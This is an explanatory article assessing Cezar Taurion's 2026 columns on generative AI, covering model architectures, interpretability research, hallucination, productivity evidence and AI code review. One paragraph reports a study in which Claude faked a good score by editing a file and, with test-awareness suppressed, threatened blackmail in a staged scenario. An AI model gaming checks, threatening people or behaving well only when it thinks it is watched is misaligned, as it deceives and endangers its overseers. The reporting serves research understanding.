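# Cezar Taurion on generative AI and ChatGPT: what the models can do, the hype, and his advice to companies

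## Who Cezar Taurion is and how he explains generative AI

Cezar Taurion is a Brazilian technology consultant, speaker and columnist who has worked in information technology since the late 1970s. He writes in Portuguese for executives and software professionals. In 2026 he writes mainly about generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code resembling its training data. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022.

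Taurion studied economics and computer science and has an MBA in services marketing, according to the author biography beside iMasters' *A verdadeira história da IA generativa* ("The true history of generative AI", 2026). He has published since 2010 on iMasters, a Brazilian portal for software developers. The biography credits him with seven books, on subjects including open-source software, grid computing, embedded software, cloud computing and big data. It doesn't list AI, which suggests that nobody has updated it for a while.

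His job title there may be just as old. The biography presents him as CEO of Litteris Consulting, a post he held in May 2015, when RNP, Brazil's national research and education network, interviewed him for *We have to prepare our society for the 21st century* (2015). But in January 2017, Taurion (2017) signed *Não é o peixe grande que come o peixe pequeno* as a partner at KICK Ventures and vice-president of innovation at the Instituto Smart City Business America, without mentioning Litteris. Before Litteris he worked at IBM. The state IT company Serpro introduced him as "IBM Chief Evangelist" in *Quatro ondas tecnológicas fazem "tsunami" na TI*, an interview ahead of a talk on big data. In this industry, an evangelist is someone a company pays to win people over to its technology.

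Taurion also sells advice on generative AI. He opens iMasters' *Os agentes de IA podem se tornar a futura dívida técnica* (2026) with his working meeting with the chief technology officer of a large company, then recommends the sort of platform and governance work that companies hire consultants to do. His commercial interest doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but readers should know about it. In *Who is Cezar Taurion?*, Elena Freeman pitches him to brands for keynote talks and corporate workshops and puts his following at more than 72,000. Freeman works for Favikon, an influencer-marketing firm, so the profile is an advertisement. It describes his posts as "never hype-driven", which is hard to reconcile with his 2017 essay, where he told companies that digital transformation was the new rule of the game and that the market would expel firms that lagged behind.

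Taurion was writing about AI well before ChatGPT. The *deep learning* page of NeoFeed, a Brazilian business news site, lists two of his columns from 2019. One covers the techniques behind driverless cars and real-time translation. The other covers the potential and limits of AI, and its summary already contains his current view that obstacles are no reason to give up on the technology and that understanding them guards against false expectations. He was still writing for NeoFeed in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out.

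Taurion has recently been publishing about three columns a week on iMasters. His author box there listed 229 articles on *A IA está acelerando o desenvolvimento ou a dívida técnica?* (2026), dated 12 June, 242 on *A IA deixou de ser um problema de modelos* (2026), dated 15 July, and 246 six days later. That is 17 columns in 39 days, compared with an average of about 15 a year since 2010. Because they are short opinion pieces written at this pace, it would be unfair to hold any one of them to the standard of a study.

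The view count in the same box does not measure readership. On 12 June it was 5,244,100, which is exactly the square of the number of articles, 229, multiplied by 100. The same formula gives the exact totals for 29 June, 15 July and 21 July.

### The basic terms

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token. Tokens are the units of text the model reads and produces, each a word or part of a word. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers to improve its predictions.

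If the text so far is "The coffee is too hot to", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 80% to "drink", 6% to "touch" and almost 0% to "Wednesday" (the numbers are invented for illustration). The software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces an entire essay, one token at a time.

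No step in the loop checks facts. A hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources. Models hallucinate partly because they are trained to produce likely text. One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents, such as a company's contracts, and gives them to the model with the question so that it can base its answer on them.

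An agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can act as well as answer questions, for example by cancelling an order instead of only explaining how to cancel it. The corporate agents that Taurion describes in iMasters combine LLMs with RAG databases, stored memories, older company systems and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). Much of his advice to companies is about keeping such agents reliable.

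### The column of 29 June 2026

Taurion makes a point of teaching his classes how generative AI developed, because almost everyone assumes it began with ChatGPT. His iMasters column is a written version of that lesson. He argues that generative models have existed for decades, but that they changed in the 2010s with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Deep learning let networks produce new data as well as classify existing data.

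He could have made the point about decades more forcefully. In 1948, 74 years before ChatGPT, the mathematician Claude Shannon generated English-looking sentences by choosing each word according to how often it followed the one before. This was next-word prediction using only the previous word as context.

Taurion starts his explanation of generative AI with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator turns random numbers into, for example, an image. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Taurion compares them to a forger and an expert who each get better because the other does, until the forgeries are very convincing.

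The comparison is a good one, and it maps closely onto the mathematics. Write D(x) for the probability that the discriminator gives to a real image x, and G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random numbers z. Both networks train on one quantity:

average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity by scoring real images high and fakes low, and adjusts the generator to lower it by producing fakes that score high. Ideally, the fakes end up matching the real data so well that the discriminator outputs one half for every image. The forger metaphor falls short because a real forger can study the originals, while the generator never receives a real image. It learns about them only through the discriminator's scores, which is one reason GANs are notoriously unstable to train.

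The next type of model is the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and another rebuilds the image from the list. The "variational" part is that the first network outputs a range of values instead of a single point, and training pushes these ranges towards a standard bell curve. Feeding the second network random numbers drawn from that curve then produces a new image. VAEs train smoothly, but their pictures tend to be blurry.

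Autoregressive models generate an item piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it. The coffee example above works this way. Taurion rightly notes that the idea is older than the Transformer and also applies to pixels.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, software adds a known amount of random noise to a real image, and the network learns to estimate what was added. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and gradually subtracts the network's estimate, often over dozens of steps. Taurion says these models produce more realistic images and train more steadily, and that they became the dominant technology in systems such as Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator.

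Taurion ends his explanation with the Transformer, which a group of researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central mechanism, attention, computes how much weight to give the other tokens for each token, then mixes in information from them according to those weights. In "the bank raised its rates", a heavy weight between "bank" and "rates" helps distinguish a financial bank from a riverbank. Earlier language networks processed text in order, but a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits modern chips. Taurion attributes the rise of LLMs to this ability to scale to large amounts of data.

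Taurion is plainly right that ChatGPT did not mark the birth of generative AI, but his argument for this is odd. More than half of the column concerns images, and GANs get the most space, though they contributed very little to ChatGPT. GANs suit text badly because the generator learns through tiny changes to its output, such as making a pixel slightly darker, and a token like "cat" can't be changed slightly. He gives only one sentence to ChatGPT's actual ancestors, the autoregressive language models from Shannon's word tables onwards.

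The list of families also mixes terms for how a model generates output, such as "autoregressive", with terms for how its network is structured, such as "Transformer". ChatGPT's language model is both, and many recent diffusion models also use Transformers. A student who memorises the five names as successive inventions will struggle to classify almost any current product.

### Were GANs the first to make photorealistic images?

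Taurion writes in iMasters that GANs, proposed in 2014, were the first deep-learning architecture capable of producing photorealistic images good enough to impress the scientific community.

In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues showed handwritten digits, small greyscale faces and colour pictures 32 pixels on a side. Many of the colour pictures were blobs in which it is hard to make out any object. The researchers said they were not claiming that their samples were better than those of existing methods. A year later, in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015), Denton, Chintala and colleagues asked people to tell real thumbnails from generated ones. People mistook images from a standard GAN for real ones about 10% of the time. For the new version, which started with a coarse image and added finer detail in steps,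 the figure was about 40%.

GANs began producing large, convincing faces in late 2017, when researchers at the chip company NVIDIA trained them in stages, from tiny images up to 1,024 pixels on a side. NVIDIA's StyleGAN followed at the end of 2018. It powered This Person Does Not Exist, a website Taurion reminds his readers of, which showed a new generated portrait with every refresh. Taurion therefore names the right family of models, but his date, if read literally, is off by about three years. With the date corrected, his claim holds up well, at least for faces, where no rival method had produced anything comparable by then.

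Taurion also says that people used neural networks mainly to recognise patterns or make predictions until GANs showed that networks could also create. His description of the main uses is fair, but networks could already create before GANs. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had a deep network generating handwritten digits in 2006, and Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published the variational autoencoder in December 2013, about six months before the GAN paper. Taurion dates only two of his model families, GANs and Transformers, so readers can't tell from his account that this work came first.

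### Do new architectures leave the old ones standing?

Taurion concludes that new architectures rarely replace earlier ones completely, since each solves certain problems better. He says GANs remain extremely competitive where speed matters and in jobs such as restoring or enlarging images. His examples include GFPGAN, which repairs old photographs of faces, and Real-ESRGAN, which increases resolution.

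His claim about speed is credible because a GAN produces an image in one pass through the network, while a standard diffusion model needs many. But he overstates accuracy when he says that SRGAN, an earlier tool for enlarging images, reconstructs poor images with great fidelity. SRGAN's developers found that a version without adversarial training came closer to the original pixel for pixel, although people preferred the look of the adversarial version. The network fills in detail that looks right, which is fine for family photos but much less acceptable for medical scans or number plates.

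Diffusion models have displaced GANs in general image generation. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol of OpenAI titled a 2021 paper *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, and the popular text-to-image systems also adopted diffusion. Adversarial training is still used as a component. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, and the autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds the image was trained partly with a discriminator. In 2023 its maker, Stability AI, used a discriminator again to cut the number of denoising steps, in one product to a single step. Stable Diffusion therefore combines three of Taurion's families in one program, which is better evidence for his point than any of his examples.

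OpenAI's first DALL·E, in 2021, was an autoregressive model that produced pictures token by token. The company switched to diffusion for DALL·E 2, then returned to an autoregressive model for the image generator it built into ChatGPT in March 2025.

Still, the words "rarely" and "completely" make his claim hard to refute and not very informative, because almost nothing in software disappears completely. He leaves out recurrent networks, which read text in order and dominated machine translation until the Transformer displaced them within a few years. Researchers still develop descendants of them, so they count as survivors by Taurion's standard, but that survival would have done little to help a company that had built its translation product on one in 2016.

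## What he says language models can and cannot do

Someone at one of Taurion's talks asked him whether an LLM knows when it is writing a poem and when it is writing a line of code. In his iMasters column *Um LLM sabe quando está escrevendo uma poesia* (7 July 2026), he says the answer depends on what "know" means. If it means being aware of one's own activity, like a writer who decides to write a poem, he says no, because an LLM has no consciousness, intentions, emotions or subjective experience. But he thinks the usual dismissive reply, that the model only predicts the next token, is true and explains very little.

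He took up related questions in two more iMasters columns within a week. In the title of the first, on 10 July, he asks whether AI creates knowledge and suggests that this may be the wrong question. In the title of the second, on 13 July, he says that a new paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, explains better how LLMs work but doesn't prove that they think. Much of the disagreement about all three questions is over what verbs such as "create" and "think" mean.

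### Does a model know it is writing a poem?

Taurion first explains how a language model processes a question. The model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Dozens of Transformer layers then revise these lists. Each layer applies attention and then a feed-forward network, which processes every token's list separately. By the last layer, the lists reflect context, grammar, meaning and style.

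Taurion writes that the pattern of activations, the numbers passing through the network, changes with the kind of text the model is producing. During a poem the pattern favours rhythm and metaphor, and during programming it favours formal syntax and logical consistency. He says no rule labels the text as poetry and no variable switches the model into "poet mode". Because the pattern spreads across millions of artificial neurons, he concludes that there are no "poetry neurons" or "code neurons".

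His account of the layers is sound, but his conclusion is too strong. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee and colleagues searched seven language models for neurons that track features of a text. In the middle layers they found what looked like dedicated neurons for broad context, including one that responds to French. Whether a text is in French is much the same kind of feature as whether it is in Python.

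A representation can also involve thousands of neurons and still work as a single variable. Suppose a layer has 4,000 activations, h₁ to h₄₀₀₀. Researchers can record them for many passages of code and verse, then look for weights that make this sum high for code and low for verse:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₀₀h₄₀₀₀

If the same weights also sort passages that the researchers held back, the layer contains a variable that distinguishes code from verse, though no single neuron holds it. This method, called a linear probe, doesn't show that the model uses the variable. To show that, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

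In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave an older Claude model the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. Before the model wrote any of the second line, they found activity for "rabbit", the rhyme it was about to use. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green". The model had selected a rhyme in advance and wrote the line to end on it. This is a long way from a poet deciding to write a poem, but it is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that LLMs have no intentions.

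Taurion explains what an LLM lacks with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In Taurion's version, Mary is a scientist, blind from birth, who knows a great deal about optics and colour but has never seen red. An LLM likewise learns how people write about love, snow or music without having experienced any of them. In Jackson's original, Mary has normal sight but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Jackson's argument is that if she learns something when she leaves the room and sees red, her complete physical knowledge had left something out.

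Taurion's argument also depends on the original version. He says the analogy is imperfect because Mary can have experiences and just hasn't had this one yet, while an LLM has none at all. A woman blind from birth is a poor example of someone who just hasn't seen red yet. He also states as fact that LLMs have no experiences, though nobody has a test for this.

### What Anthropic found inside Claude

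The paper mentioned in the title of his 13 July column is almost certainly a study of Claude's inner workings that Anthropic published on 6 July. The study was big news in the Brazilian technology press. Four days before Taurion's column, iMasters' own newsroom had covered it in *Anthropic revela o espaço J, a mente oculta onde o Claude raciocina* (2026), whose title describes a "hidden mind" where Claude reasons.

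Anthropic's researchers found a set of activation patterns in Claude, each tied to a word, and named it the J-space. It emerged during training without anyone designing it. Unlike a chain of thought, which is text a model writes for itself while working on a problem, a pattern in the J-space can be active without Claude writing the word. The researchers read some of the patterns with a technique called the J-lens, then edited the patterns to see whether Claude's answers would change to match.

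In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it was active in the J-space. When they replaced it with "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight. In another experiment, they replaced France with China, and this one edit changed Claude's answers about the capital, language and currency to Beijing, Chinese and the yuan.

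The swaps are much better evidence than the J-lens readings alone, because in those readings "spider" might have been active as a by-product, with no effect on the answer. The answer "six" after the swap means that a later step in the network used the word. The China result also makes a memorised question-and-answer pair an unlikely explanation, because a single edit shifted three different answers in the right direction.

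Claude could also report on the J-space and, to some extent, control it. When the researchers told it to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked highest, and after they swapped "soccer" for "rugby", Claude answered rugby. When they told it to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence, "orange" and "fruits" became active, but neither word appeared in the copy.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. With it switched off, Claude remained fluent on simple questions but lost its capacity for multi-step reasoning. This supports Taurion's caution in one respect, because it shows that fluent prose is not a reliable sign that a model can reason in several steps.

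Some of the findings matter for safety. In a test based on a real audit, Claude was supposed to improve a system's score but instead edited a file to fake a good result, while "manipulation" was active in the J-space. In a staged blackmail scenario, "fake" and "fictional" were active before Claude had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns linked to noticing a test, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had previously refused to do. Some of its good behaviour may therefore depend on recognising that it is being tested.

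The researchers interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many processes in parallel and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a channel those processes share. They claim that the J-space serves as this channel in Claude. Their claim is about access consciousness, which they define by function, not phenomenal consciousness, the capacity to feel. They don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they doubt that any experiment could currently prove that it does.

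If thinking requires feeling, Taurion's verdict matches the researchers' and is more careful than his column of six days earlier, which ruled out experience altogether. But if thinking means reaching an intermediate conclusion and using it to reach the next, the spider experiment demonstrates it very directly. The iMasters newsroom read the experiment that way and wrote that Claude really does use the space to think. Geoffrey Hinton had expressed a similar view three years earlier, when he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word well. The swaps are evidence for his view that some reasoning happens between the question and the answer.

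Anthropic's vocabulary made the argument worse. *Claude "pensa sozinho"?* (Salvatico, 2026), a report for the Brazilian technology site Canaltech, says the company's publicity for the study described Claude as thinking and as having things "in its head". Gustavo Torrente, who teaches AI at the Brazilian college FIAP, told Salvatico that the research was interesting but objected to words such as "anxiety", "consciousness" and "thoughts". Torrente has a point about "anxiety", which implies a feeling. "Thoughts" is easier to defend, at least when it refers to an intermediate word between a question and its answer, and replacing that word changes the answer.

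### Why models hallucinate

In his 7 July column, Taurion says that reducing an LLM to next-token prediction is like reducing the brain to firing its next action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell. This is a good reply to people who think the phrase "next-token prediction" settles what LLMs can do. But the comparison fails in one respect, because next-token prediction is the model's training goal as well as its basic operation, and that goal affects what the model does when it lacks the answer.

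Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set out the effect in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Anyone can use a language model to sort true statements from false ones, by checking whether it gives each statement a probability above some threshold. A model that almost never produced falsehoods would be an excellent sorter. So wherever sorting is hard, the model must also produce falsehoods. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, the result is:

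rate of false outputs ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

Half the statements in the sorting test are true and half are false. Birthdays of obscure people are hard to sort because no pattern connects a name with a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They reason that the number of facts that appear once helps indicate how many the text missed, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can assume there are plenty of others still to see.

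A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess instead during the next stage of development, when companies tune them to do well on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either an error or "I don't know". If a model has 20% confidence in a date, guessing scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If each error loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so abstaining is better. With a penalty of c points, guessing is better than abstaining only when confidence is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point one. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can use it to decide whether to answer.

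Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper show that the usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, can favor a model that makes many more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half the time.

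Error rates still vary a great deal among chatbots in 2026. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web. Not all of these errors are hallucinations in Kalai's sense, since an outdated answer may once have been correct.

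In his iMasters column of 15 July, Taurion writes that a chatbot's wrong answer normally makes for a bad experience, while an agent that mistakenly approves a transaction or sends an email can cause a financial, regulatory or security incident. He also wants document retrieval systems to detect when the evidence is insufficient for a reliable answer.

The distinction is useful, but he makes wrong answers sound too harmless. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The chatbot had only answered a question. A wrong answer about a voting deadline can also keep someone from voting.

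### Does AI create knowledge?

Four months after Taurion raised this question, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

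It concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more products to combine, about 2.4 quintillion for 20 rows. The determinant has a shortcut that needs only a few thousand operations at that size. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

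These proofs leave no serious doubt that LLMs can solve new problems. The models had no existing proof to copy, and both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In his 7 July column, Taurion had described as contested the broader view that LLMs have internal structures rich enough to generalise and solve new problems.

Whether this counts as creating knowledge depends on the definition, but it fairly clearly does under philosophers' traditional definition of knowledge as, roughly, justified true belief. Most specialists already believed, correctly, that VP ≠ VNP, but they had no proof. The models supplied one, so people now know something they previously only believed, whether or not the models themselves believe anything.

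Lean can confirm that a proof's conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the model that wrote the proof understands it. Researchers could test understanding by seeing whether the model can adapt the idea to a related problem. The J-space swaps suggest another test, changing one idea in the middle of an argument to see whether the rest adjusts.

Lean also helps explain how models can settle a problem this hard while chatbots still get voting rules wrong. It rejects a proof with even one invented step, however plausible, and the system has to try again. Most questions people ask chatbots have no such checker.

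The sociologist of science Harry Collins thinks this difference marks the limit of what AI can discover. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he argues that computers can find things humans can't, provided they work in a closed space with fixed rules or clean data. But in frontier science, scientists first have to agree on what counts as data, and often have to invent words for what they find. His example is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. It found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws, after people had separated that data from the noise.

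VP ≠ VNP fits inside a closed space, so the proofs don't refute Collins. But his conclusion that AI can never make a genuine scientific discovery goes further than his argument supports. He credits computers with discovery work in protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize. He also rests his case on AI's lack of involvement with practising scientists, but people can change that by using these systems differently.

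Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver mistérios do Universo* reports a narrower complaint from some researchers, that machines lack the "taste" to choose which questions are worth asking. It also reports that an OpenAI agent solved 49 of 50 new problems set by experts. People chose the questions both there and in the VP ≠ VNP proofs, so neither result shows whether machines have that taste.

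## What he says about hype, productivity and jobs

Executives mostly want to know whether models with these abilities will earn their companies money. In several columns from June and July 2026, Taurion argues that little of the usual evidence shows whether they will. People tend to confuse four things. Use means that people in a company work with AI at all, spending is what the company pays for it, productivity is output per hour of work, and profit is revenue minus costs.

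A company can use AI more and spend more on it without making more profit. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Suppose a company pays R$200 a month for each of 100 support staff to use such an assistant. If customers don't call more often and the company keeps everyone on full hours, the staff spend the time they save waiting for calls, and profit falls by R$20,000 a month.

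### Learning AI without believing the hype

In *Aprender IA virou diferencial. Acreditar no hype não é obrigatório* (iMasters, 2 July 2026), Taurion describes a conversation with a colleague about how companies recruit technology staff. The colleague thought it hardly mattered whether you believe the hype about AI, because recruiters do, and that is enough to affect your career. Taurion agrees that learning AI is no longer optional for much of the market, but he doesn't accept demand for AI skills as evidence that AI is having the economic effect its promoters promise.

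He is right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a course costs R$2,000 and raises by ten percentage points your chance of getting a job that pays R$3,000 a month more. Your expected gain in the first year is 0.10 × R$36,000 = R$3,600, so the course is worth taking. The employer's productivity doesn't enter the calculation, so the course would pay off even if the employer were wasting its money on AI, as long as it kept paying the salary.

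Taurion gives a different reason for learning AI than his colleague does. He says that people who understand it are better at telling where it creates value and where a simpler solution would do. This is the better reason, since it would still hold if recruiters lost their enthusiasm.

He also points out that job descriptions mix essential skills with fashionable words. "Experience with AI" can mean building systems of agents or just using a coding assistant well, so job ads are a poor measure even of AI use. Pay is better evidence, because a higher salary costs an employer money and adding a buzzword to an ad doesn't. Dias (2026), in *O trabalho partido em dois*, uses a billion job ads to describe a market split between soaring salaries and a generation that can't get in. Still, a salary offer reflects the gain an employer expects, which may differ from the actual gain.

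Taurion mentions studies that find modest or hard-to-measure gains, but names none. He could have cited *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official employment records. Chatbot users reported saving roughly 3% of their working time, and the records showed no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The data end in 2024, though, before AI agents could do much of anyone's job.

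### Spending without a return

In the title of his 11 June column, Taurion says that the problem is spending a lot on AI without generating value, not spending too little. In the title of iMasters' *A ilusão dos tokens baratos* (2026), he says that the AI bill explodes in production. This can happen even when tokens get cheaper, because the bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls by 80% while a company replaces a chatbot with an agent that uses 20 times as many tokens, the bill quadruples (0.2 × 20 = 4).

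Estimates of how many Brazilian companies use AI depend heavily on which companies a survey covers. IBGE, the national statistics office, found that 41.9% of industrial companies with at least 100 employees used AI in 2024, up from 16.9% in 2022. Cetic.br, which surveys technology use in the country, found that 13% of companies with at least ten employees used it in 2023, the same as in 2021. The findings are compatible because most companies in the second group are small. In both surveys, a company counts as a user even if only one department has adopted AI.

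Far more companies use AI than report profiting from it. In the consulting firm McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put the effect below 5%. These are respondents' own estimates, and managers who bought the system have a reason to overstate its effect. In the Brazilian business press, *Empresas não veem retorno sobre investimento em IA* (Costa, 2026) reported that most companies saw no return on their investment.

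Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure. Labate (2026), in *Dá dinheiro mesmo?*, reports that finance chiefs are investing more while struggling to prove a financial return. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, recommends tracking the "useful intelligence" a company gets per dollar instead of the cost per token. This is a better measure, because a wrong answer is worthless however cheap it is. But nobody has a unit for useful intelligence, and Friar has a commercial interest in the question because OpenAI sells AI models.

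Moraes (2026), in *Quando investir em IA pode virar desperdício para as empresas*, more practically suggests counting the work of preparing data, reviewing answers and correcting errors. For example, a person might take 60 minutes to write a report (again, the numbers are invented). With the tool, the model drafts it in 5 minutes and a person checks it in 25. One draft in five needs another hour of repairs, which adds 12 minutes on average. The total of 42 minutes saves 18 minutes per report. A demonstration that timed only the draft would show a saving of 55 minutes.

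### Code that passes its tests

Taurion's 12 June column in iMasters is about the same hidden work in software. He says AI-written code often looks correct. It compiles, solves the immediate problem and passes its unit tests (small automatic checks that one piece of a program gives the expected output). But it can still add technical debt, which is future work created by software that functions now but is hard to understand, maintain or change. He fears companies are now producing this debt on an industrial scale.

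Suppose an online shop calculates sales tax in one place, and a model adding a checkout page copies the tax rule instead of reusing it. Every test passes. After a few more additions like this, the rule exists in five places. When the tax rate changes, a programmer updates four of them, and the shop charges some customers the wrong amount.

METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, has produced good evidence for his distinction. In August 2025 it published the results of a test in which an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge without more work. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that passed an automated benchmark. Those fixes came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, so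 the rejection rate may well be lower now.

METR also ran the best-known experiment on speed. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

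That result is now out of date. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, covered tools from the second half of 2025. Developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers now refused to do certain tasks without AI and left them out of the experiment.

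The finding that developers felt faster when they had actually slowed down has held up better. A company that measures productivity by asking its programmers may misjudge whether they sped up or slowed down, as well as by how much.

Faster coding can also coexist with the debt Taurion describes. In 2025 Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that higher AI adoption was associated with more software delivered but less stable releases. This is a correlation in survey answers, but it is what one would expect if he is right.

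### Can review keep up?

Taurion bases his argument in iMasters on the premise that the capacity to produce software grows exponentially while people's capacity to review it stays the same. In an invented example, a team can review 2,000 lines of code a day, and the amount it receives triples from 2,000 to 6,000. The team still reviews only 2,000 lines a day, so the backlog grows by 4,000 lines daily. After 20 working days it reaches 80,000 lines, or 40 days of review.

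Most managers would approve code after a quicker look rather than let that queue grow. Taurion expects this in his iMasters column of 19 June 2026, *A próxima crise da IA pode ser a falta de verificadores*. He says that producing work has become cheap while validating it remains slow and expensive, and that organisations will be tempted to deploy systems before anyone has properly checked them.

But the premise was already out of date when he wrote it. Anthropic launched an AI code reviewer in March 2026, saying that its engineers' output had tripled in a year, the same increase as in the example, and that review had become a bottleneck. After Anthropic began using the tool on its own code, the share of changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong. Anthropic sells the tool, so it had reason to publish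 flattering numbers, but review clearly can speed up.

The tool still leaves approval to a person, so part of Taurion's point holds. An AI reviewer that only adds comments improves the code but doesn't shorten the queue for human review, and may lengthen it. The backlog in the example would stop growing only if automated review cleared two-thirds of the lines so reliably that nobody needed to read them.

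Taurion distrusts that solution. In iMasters he argues that if the AI that writes and the AI that checks share the same biases and assumptions, they may approve each other's mistakes and give everyone a false sense of safety. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious error, and the reviewer normally catches 80% of errors. If its failures are independent of the writer's, 20 errors get through. If it shares the biases that caused half of the errors and so misses all 50 of them, it also misses 10 of the other 50, and 60 get through.

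There is evidence that models share blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A checker that catches 40 errors out of 100 is better than none, so this is a reason to check with a different model, or several, rather than to skip checking.

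Mechanical checkers such as compilers, tests and Lean, which checked the VP ≠ VNP proofs, don't share a model's biases. But someone has to state exactly what they should check. Specifying that the tax must come to R$18 is much easier than specifying that a colleague will understand the code in five years. Taurion's worry is therefore most justified for maintainability, the subject of his column of 12 June, and least justified for errors that a precise rule can catch.

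### Do companies need to reorganise?

In *Se a IA exige uma revolução organizacional* (iMasters, 26 June 2026), Taurion responds to an article calling for radical change in how companies organise themselves. He observes that the companies building the most advanced models still have formal hierarchies, budgets and functional departments, and that the consultancies recommending radical change haven't made it themselves.

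He argues that hierarchies do more than move information. Resources are limited, interests conflict, and someone has to take the risk and answer for the result. He says AI can make coordination cheaper but can't remove the need for it, and that a company can delegate tasks to AI but not accountability. He also dislikes the article's sense of urgency, a change from his 2017 essay, which told companies that the market would expel laggards.

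The argument about accountability is good. The one about big technology companies is weaker, because successful firms are often slow to change structures that have worked for them. There were also exceptions by then. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey's payments company Block announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and Dorsey said that AI tools made smaller, flatter teams possible. Cutting nearly half the staff is not an incremental change, though AI may be only part of the reason, since Block had hired heavily during the pandemic.

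Taurion supports his case with the history of electricity, the internet and cloud computing, which all took a long time to spread. In many cases the main productivity gains came decades later. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factories first used an electric motor to turn the same long shafts that a steam engine had turned. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

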